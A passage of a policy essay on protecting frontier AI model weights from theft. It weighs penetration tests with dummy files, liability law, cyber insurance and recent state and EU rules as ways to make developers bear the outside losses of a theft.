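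A realistic test of a developer's defences would be better evidence than years without a known theft. The developer could place a harmless file, the same size as its weights, behind the same defences and hire a team to steal it. A company of Anthropic's size could easily afford to imitate RAND's SL4 attacker, apart from the state backing. If several such teams failed or set off alarms early, good defence would become a much better explanation for the lack of known thefts. If they got the file out unnoticed, the lack of known thefts would be very weak evidence of good defence. Cathedral's intrusion was not a test of this kind, because it reached business systems and Anthropic says the weights were never exposed. It did show that monitoring caught only part of what a skilled intruder was doing.

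Records of failed attempts would also be evidence of how well a developer protects its weights. If it had detected many intruders, most of them long before they got near the weights, it would probably catch most of the others. If it had detected none, it would have to explain why nobody had tried to steal something so valuable. Fake weights of the kind that Anthropic planned in 2024 could help reveal attempts, because no employee has a legitimate reason to copy them. A thief who recognised the fakes would leave them alone, so finding them untouched is weaker evidence than finding them copied.

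Developers may also be able to identify stolen copies. The leaked Mistral model carried a hidden mark identifying it, and Banerjee's secret phrase would serve the same purpose. Neither the mark nor the phrase helps if an intelligence service keeps the copy to itself. A foreign model that behaves like Claude or GPT is poor evidence of theft, because distillation can produce the same resemblance. American intelligence agencies might learn of a secret copy by spying on the thief, but might not want to reveal how they knew.

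The companies already hold some of the missing evidence, and they would reveal more by answering Khanna's letter honestly than they have in their public statements. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident", whether or not it has caused harm. This matters because a spy agency could use stolen weights for years before anyone traced an injury to them. However, a developer can report only the thefts it detects, and the Google engineer's case suggests that even a simple theft can go unnoticed for more than a year.

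## Can law or insurance make developers bear the outside losses?

The losses that a theft causes others stop being external if the developer has to pay for them or prevent them. Victims could sue the developer after the harm, insurers could charge it higher premiums for poor security, and governments could require it to protect its weights.

### Suing the developer

American victims would probably have to sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. That harm includes other people's losses, so in theory negligence law could give developers enough reason to secure their weights.

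In the earlier example, a $2 billion upgrade cuts the yearly chance of theft from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If a theft would cost others $300 billion, the upgrade would spare them an expected $2.7 billion a year, and a developer that did without it would be negligent. That developer would face expected damages of $3 billion a year (1 percent of $300 billion), so it would do better to buy the upgrade.

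Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence suits general-purpose AI models better than other kinds of liability, partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Under strict liability, the main alternative, a developer would pay for harm however careful it had been. Under negligence, a court must decide what security is reasonable. If no company can yet reach SL5, a court is unlikely to find a developer negligent for falling short of it, so people harmed by the most capable states' thefts might recover nothing.

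A thief's crime would also come between the developer's carelessness and the victim's injury, and courts sometimes excuse a careless company for this reason. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued the maker of fertiliser that the bombers had allegedly used. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the maker could not have foreseen that use. But in 2003 a federal judge let victims of the September 11 attacks sue airlines and airport security companies, because the purpose of screening passengers is to stop hijackers.

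A developer's position looks more like the airlines'. Its defences exist to stop thieves, and it has often published warnings about how its models could be misused. However, within two weeks of the September 11 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover. Congress might do the same for an AI developer it considered important to the country.

Proving where the attacker's model came from could be harder still. A hospital that lost its records to hackers would need evidence that the hackers used AI, that the AI was the developer's model, and that they ran a stolen copy rather than a customer account, a distilled imitation or an open-weight model. The best evidence would be on the hackers' own computers. If a foreign state was behind the attack, the hospital could not force that state to hand over documents and usually could not sue it in an American court.

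Some losses would give no one a legal claim. A court can award damages for an injury or a destroyed building, but no established claim covers a country's lost lead over a rival. State governments can sue AI companies over some kinds of harm, as California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but making a company pay for a shift in the balance of power would go far beyond that.

These obstacles greatly weaken the incentive. In the Gordon-Loeb example, a theft from the large developer would cost others $180 billion. If victims had an even and independent chance of clearing each of three hurdles (carelessness, the intervening crime and the source of the model), they would win one case in eight, and the developer would expect to pay $22.5 billion after a theft. Adding that to its own loss of $20 billion would raise its optimal yearly security spending from $190 million to about $280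 million and cut the chance of theft from 1 percent to 0.7 percent. If the developer had to pay for all the losses, the chance would fall to 0.32 percent. Liability would therefore achieve less than half of that reduction, even if every victim who could sue did so.

### Damage beyond what a company owns

Even a victim with a perfect case can collect only what the developer has. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes an example from the AI policy writer Dean Ball in which a malicious actor uses a model released by Anthropic to carry out a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic, which Ball took to be worth $800 billion, would be insolvent long before it had paid for all the damage. Ball concluded that market actors have little incentive to avoid such catastrophes if doing so has real costs today.

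Baker thinks "little incentive" is too vague and calculates the size of the incentive. He assumes that a company worth $800 billion could pay at most $400 billion, because it would lose much of its value in the crisis. If the $5 trillion attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society but only $40 million to the company. Under his formula for how spending reduces risk, the company would spend $13.3 million, but $35.2 million would be best for society. The $22 million difference is trivial for such a company, but without it the expected loss to society stays above $100 million instead of falling to $8.7 million.

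Ball's example concerns misuse of a released model. After a theft, the developer's assets would limit what victims could recover in the same way, but victims would probably find it harder to hold the developer responsible because it did not choose to supply the thief. If victims won one case in eight, the incentive in Baker's example would shrink from $40 million to $5 million.

The limit matters only for the very largest disasters. A developer worth $1 trillion could probably pay for $50 billion of damage from a cyberattack, though not for a pandemic. Lawfare cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States.

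A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would get around the limit by holding all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for. It is modeled on American state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the debts of an insurer that fails. Suppose there are five developers, each able to pay $400 billion, and a theft from one of them leads to $1 trillion of damage. The robbed developer would pay $400 billion and the other four would pay $150 billion each.

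The robbed developer still has only $400 billion at stake, so its own incentive hasn't changed. But its competitors now have a strong reason to check its security and complain if it is poor. To do that they would need to see defences that developers normally hide from one another.

American nuclear operators have shared liability in a similar way since 1975. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the reactors contribute. However, the law caps their total liability and excludes claims arising from an act of war.

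### What insurance covers

Cyber insurance typically pays for investigating a break-in, restoring systems, income lost while they are down, and lawsuits by people whose data the company lost. It usually doesn't pay for the lost value of the company's own stolen secrets, so a developer can't easily insure the weights themselves. Insurance might help with claims from outsiders, since many cyber and general liability policies already cover risks from AI, according to EconoFact, a website where economists explain policy. Some insurers have tried to exclude such risks.

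Insurance can make a developer more careful if the premium depends on its security. Suppose an insurer covers $1 billion of claims and puts their yearly chance at 2 percent, so it charges at least $20 million a year. If better access controls would halve that chance, the premium should fall by $10 million, and the developer would buy the controls if they cost less than that. If the insurer can't tell good security from bad, it charges the same either way, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion also has no reason to care whether a theft does $2 billion of damage or $200 billion.

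Insurance policies are most likely to exclude attacks by states, which are also the hardest to prevent. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers, who refused to pay because the policies excluded war. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck in 2022 and 2023, ruling that the old wording applied only to traditional warfare.

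Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members to add exclusions to their cyber policies from March 2023. The exclusions had to cover war and any state-backed cyberattack that seriously impairs another state's security or ability to function. Some versions go further and exclude any loss from a state's cyber operations.

Under the narrower wording, a policy might still cover a quiet theft of weights, because the theft itself would not disrupt the country. If the thief then used the model to black out half the country, the insurer could refuse to pay the power company and its customers. But the insurer would first have to show that a state was responsible, which can take years and may depend on what governments are willing to say.

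Insurers also know too little to set a price. EconoFact reports that they lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear that the losses could be extremely high. Car insurers can learn from millions of accidents, but there is no confirmed public case of a frontier developer's weights being stolen. Even if insurers knew that five developers had gone three years without a theft, they could not rule out a high risk. If each company had an 18 percent chance of a theft each year, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in that time. The fair price for $1 billion of cover against the theft could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $180 million a year.

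A disaster involving stolen weights might also hit thousands of policyholders at once, but insurance works best when only a few have large losses in the same year. The sums that insurers cover are also small compared with the outside losses. According to EconoFact, Anthropic reportedly had to use some of its own money to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors.

### What the new rules require

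Governments don't have to wait for a theft. Since 2025 they have adopted several rules and agreements that bear on the security of weights.

| Rule | Status at the start of December 2026 | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but backed by a binding law | A stated goal for which attackers to stop, and defences to match | The European Commission's AI Office |
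| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public description of how the developer secures unreleased weights | The state, with no routine audits |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | A public framework that covers cybersecurity | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
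| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, with no reported security level for weights | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board |

The EU has the strongest of these rules. Its AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models and the buildings and equipment that house them, and companies can follow the code to show that they comply. Companies that follow the code must plan for insiders and for outsiders without state backing, but they largely judge for themselves which other attackers to expect. The code exempts any model less capable than one already free to download, since stealing such a model would add little harm. From August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic could owe about $2 billion.

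The three state laws share a template. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, New York copied California's wording on what a developer's published framework must cover. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with such a framework, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders.

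The New York law turns a developer's voluntary promises into legal duties, but the developer still decides what to promise, so it can comply by promising little and keeping that promise. It can also lower its standard, as Anthropic did in May 2025, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It may redact details to protect its own security, which is sensible but makes the framework harder for outsiders to judge.

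New York's definitions leave out much of the harm from stolen weights. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that caught a foreign spy agency copying its best model would therefore not have to report the theft on that ground alone. The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which human hackers directed the stolen model would fall outside that part of the definition, however much damage it did.

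The fines are small, too. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, they can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 24 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A $3 million fine would not make a $50 million security measure worth buying, though a developer might care more about the publicity.

New York has at least begun to build a staff of inspectors. It opened a registration portal on 10 November and founded a $55 million research centre that will help review developers' frameworks, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

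Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An auditor could find that a developer had skipped protections it claimed to have. But a developer whose framework never promised to stop nation-states from stealing its weights could pass the audit without being able to stop them.

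The White House accord has no legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A company that broke it would not be fined, but it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's goodwill.

### What happened in other industries

The security rules that Mitch and colleagues studied show that a rule's effect depends heavily on who checks compliance. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, American electricity companies had voluntary reliability standards for decades, but some didn't fully follow them. Congress made the standards mandatory after the grid's largest blackout, in 2003.

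Compulsory rules also worked badly when companies assessed themselves. For years, the US health department mostly relied on hospitals and insurers to judge how well they protected medical records. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let its contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some did not use a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win defense work.

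New York and California could repeat this mistake if they take developers' frameworks on trust. But they have only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, whereas the health privacy law covers more than a million organisations and at one point had 60 investigators to enforce it. Government staff could test each developer's defences by trying to break in, as Mitch and colleagues suggest for the strictest system they describe. That system would require an act of Congress and could set a goal of stopping attacks by nation states.

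Rules can also go out of date or expire. Inspectors found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and the law behind the programme expired in 2023.

Regulators have trusted market forces least in nuclear power. A company can't run a reactor without a licence, and it must keep armed guards who can hold off a small, well-equipped group of attackers. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) doesn't require an applicant to protect a plant against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or anyone else. In 1968 a federal appeals court upheld the regulator's refusal to require that a planned reactor near Miami be able to withstand an attack from Cuba, as an objector had wanted. The rule was still listed in the eCFR, the online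 edition of federal regulations, in July 2026.

The reasoning behind the nuclear rule is that defending the country is the government's job, and that no power company could afford to do it. If lawmakers treated AI developers the same way, they would require protection up to about SL3 and leave defence against states to the government. But the government can defend a reactor from outside, with an air force and the threat of retaliation. It can't do much about a spy who copies a file from a company's network unless it helps secure that network. The threat of retaliation is also weaker when nobody notices the theft. A similar exemption for weights would therefore leave a serious gap in protection against states unless the government also helped developers defend themselves, for example by vetting staff or sharing intelligence.

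### Slower developers and fewer of them

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow American developers down while competitors in China carry on. A rule that applies to every American developer at least keeps any one of them from falling behind the others, but it doesn't slow foreign competitors. The objection is therefore stronger against rules that slow research a great deal than against rules that mostly cost money.

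Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models both sides of this trade-off. One company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier may spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. A legal minimum increases spending, but a strict one cuts profits and might slow the use of AI or drive the supplier out of the market. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. Counting catastrophic losses would justify a stricter minimum but would not make it cheaper to meet.

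Rules also tend to favour large companies, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If secure facilities and audits cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, but 10 percent of revenue for a company with annual sales of $500 million. Mitch and colleagues report that security rules for defence contractors have deterred some small firms from seeking the work.

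New York addresses this objection by applying its framework requirement only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as reporting incidents. This protects competition, but a model's value to a thief doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A start-up with a very capable model and few sales would be an attractive target and would have the least money to protect itself. A threshold based on the model's capabilities would match the danger better, and the government could subsidise security for companies too small to afford it.

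Detailed rules might also require the wrong things. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for such rules to keep up, and that mandatory transparency is the right place to start. The neglected guidance for chemical plants supports the first point. However, a rule can specify the result and let developers choose the method, for instance by requiring each developer to stop a hired team from stealing a dummy file. Such a rule would need revising less often than a list of approved products, and developers could switch to cheaper ways of passing the test if they found them.
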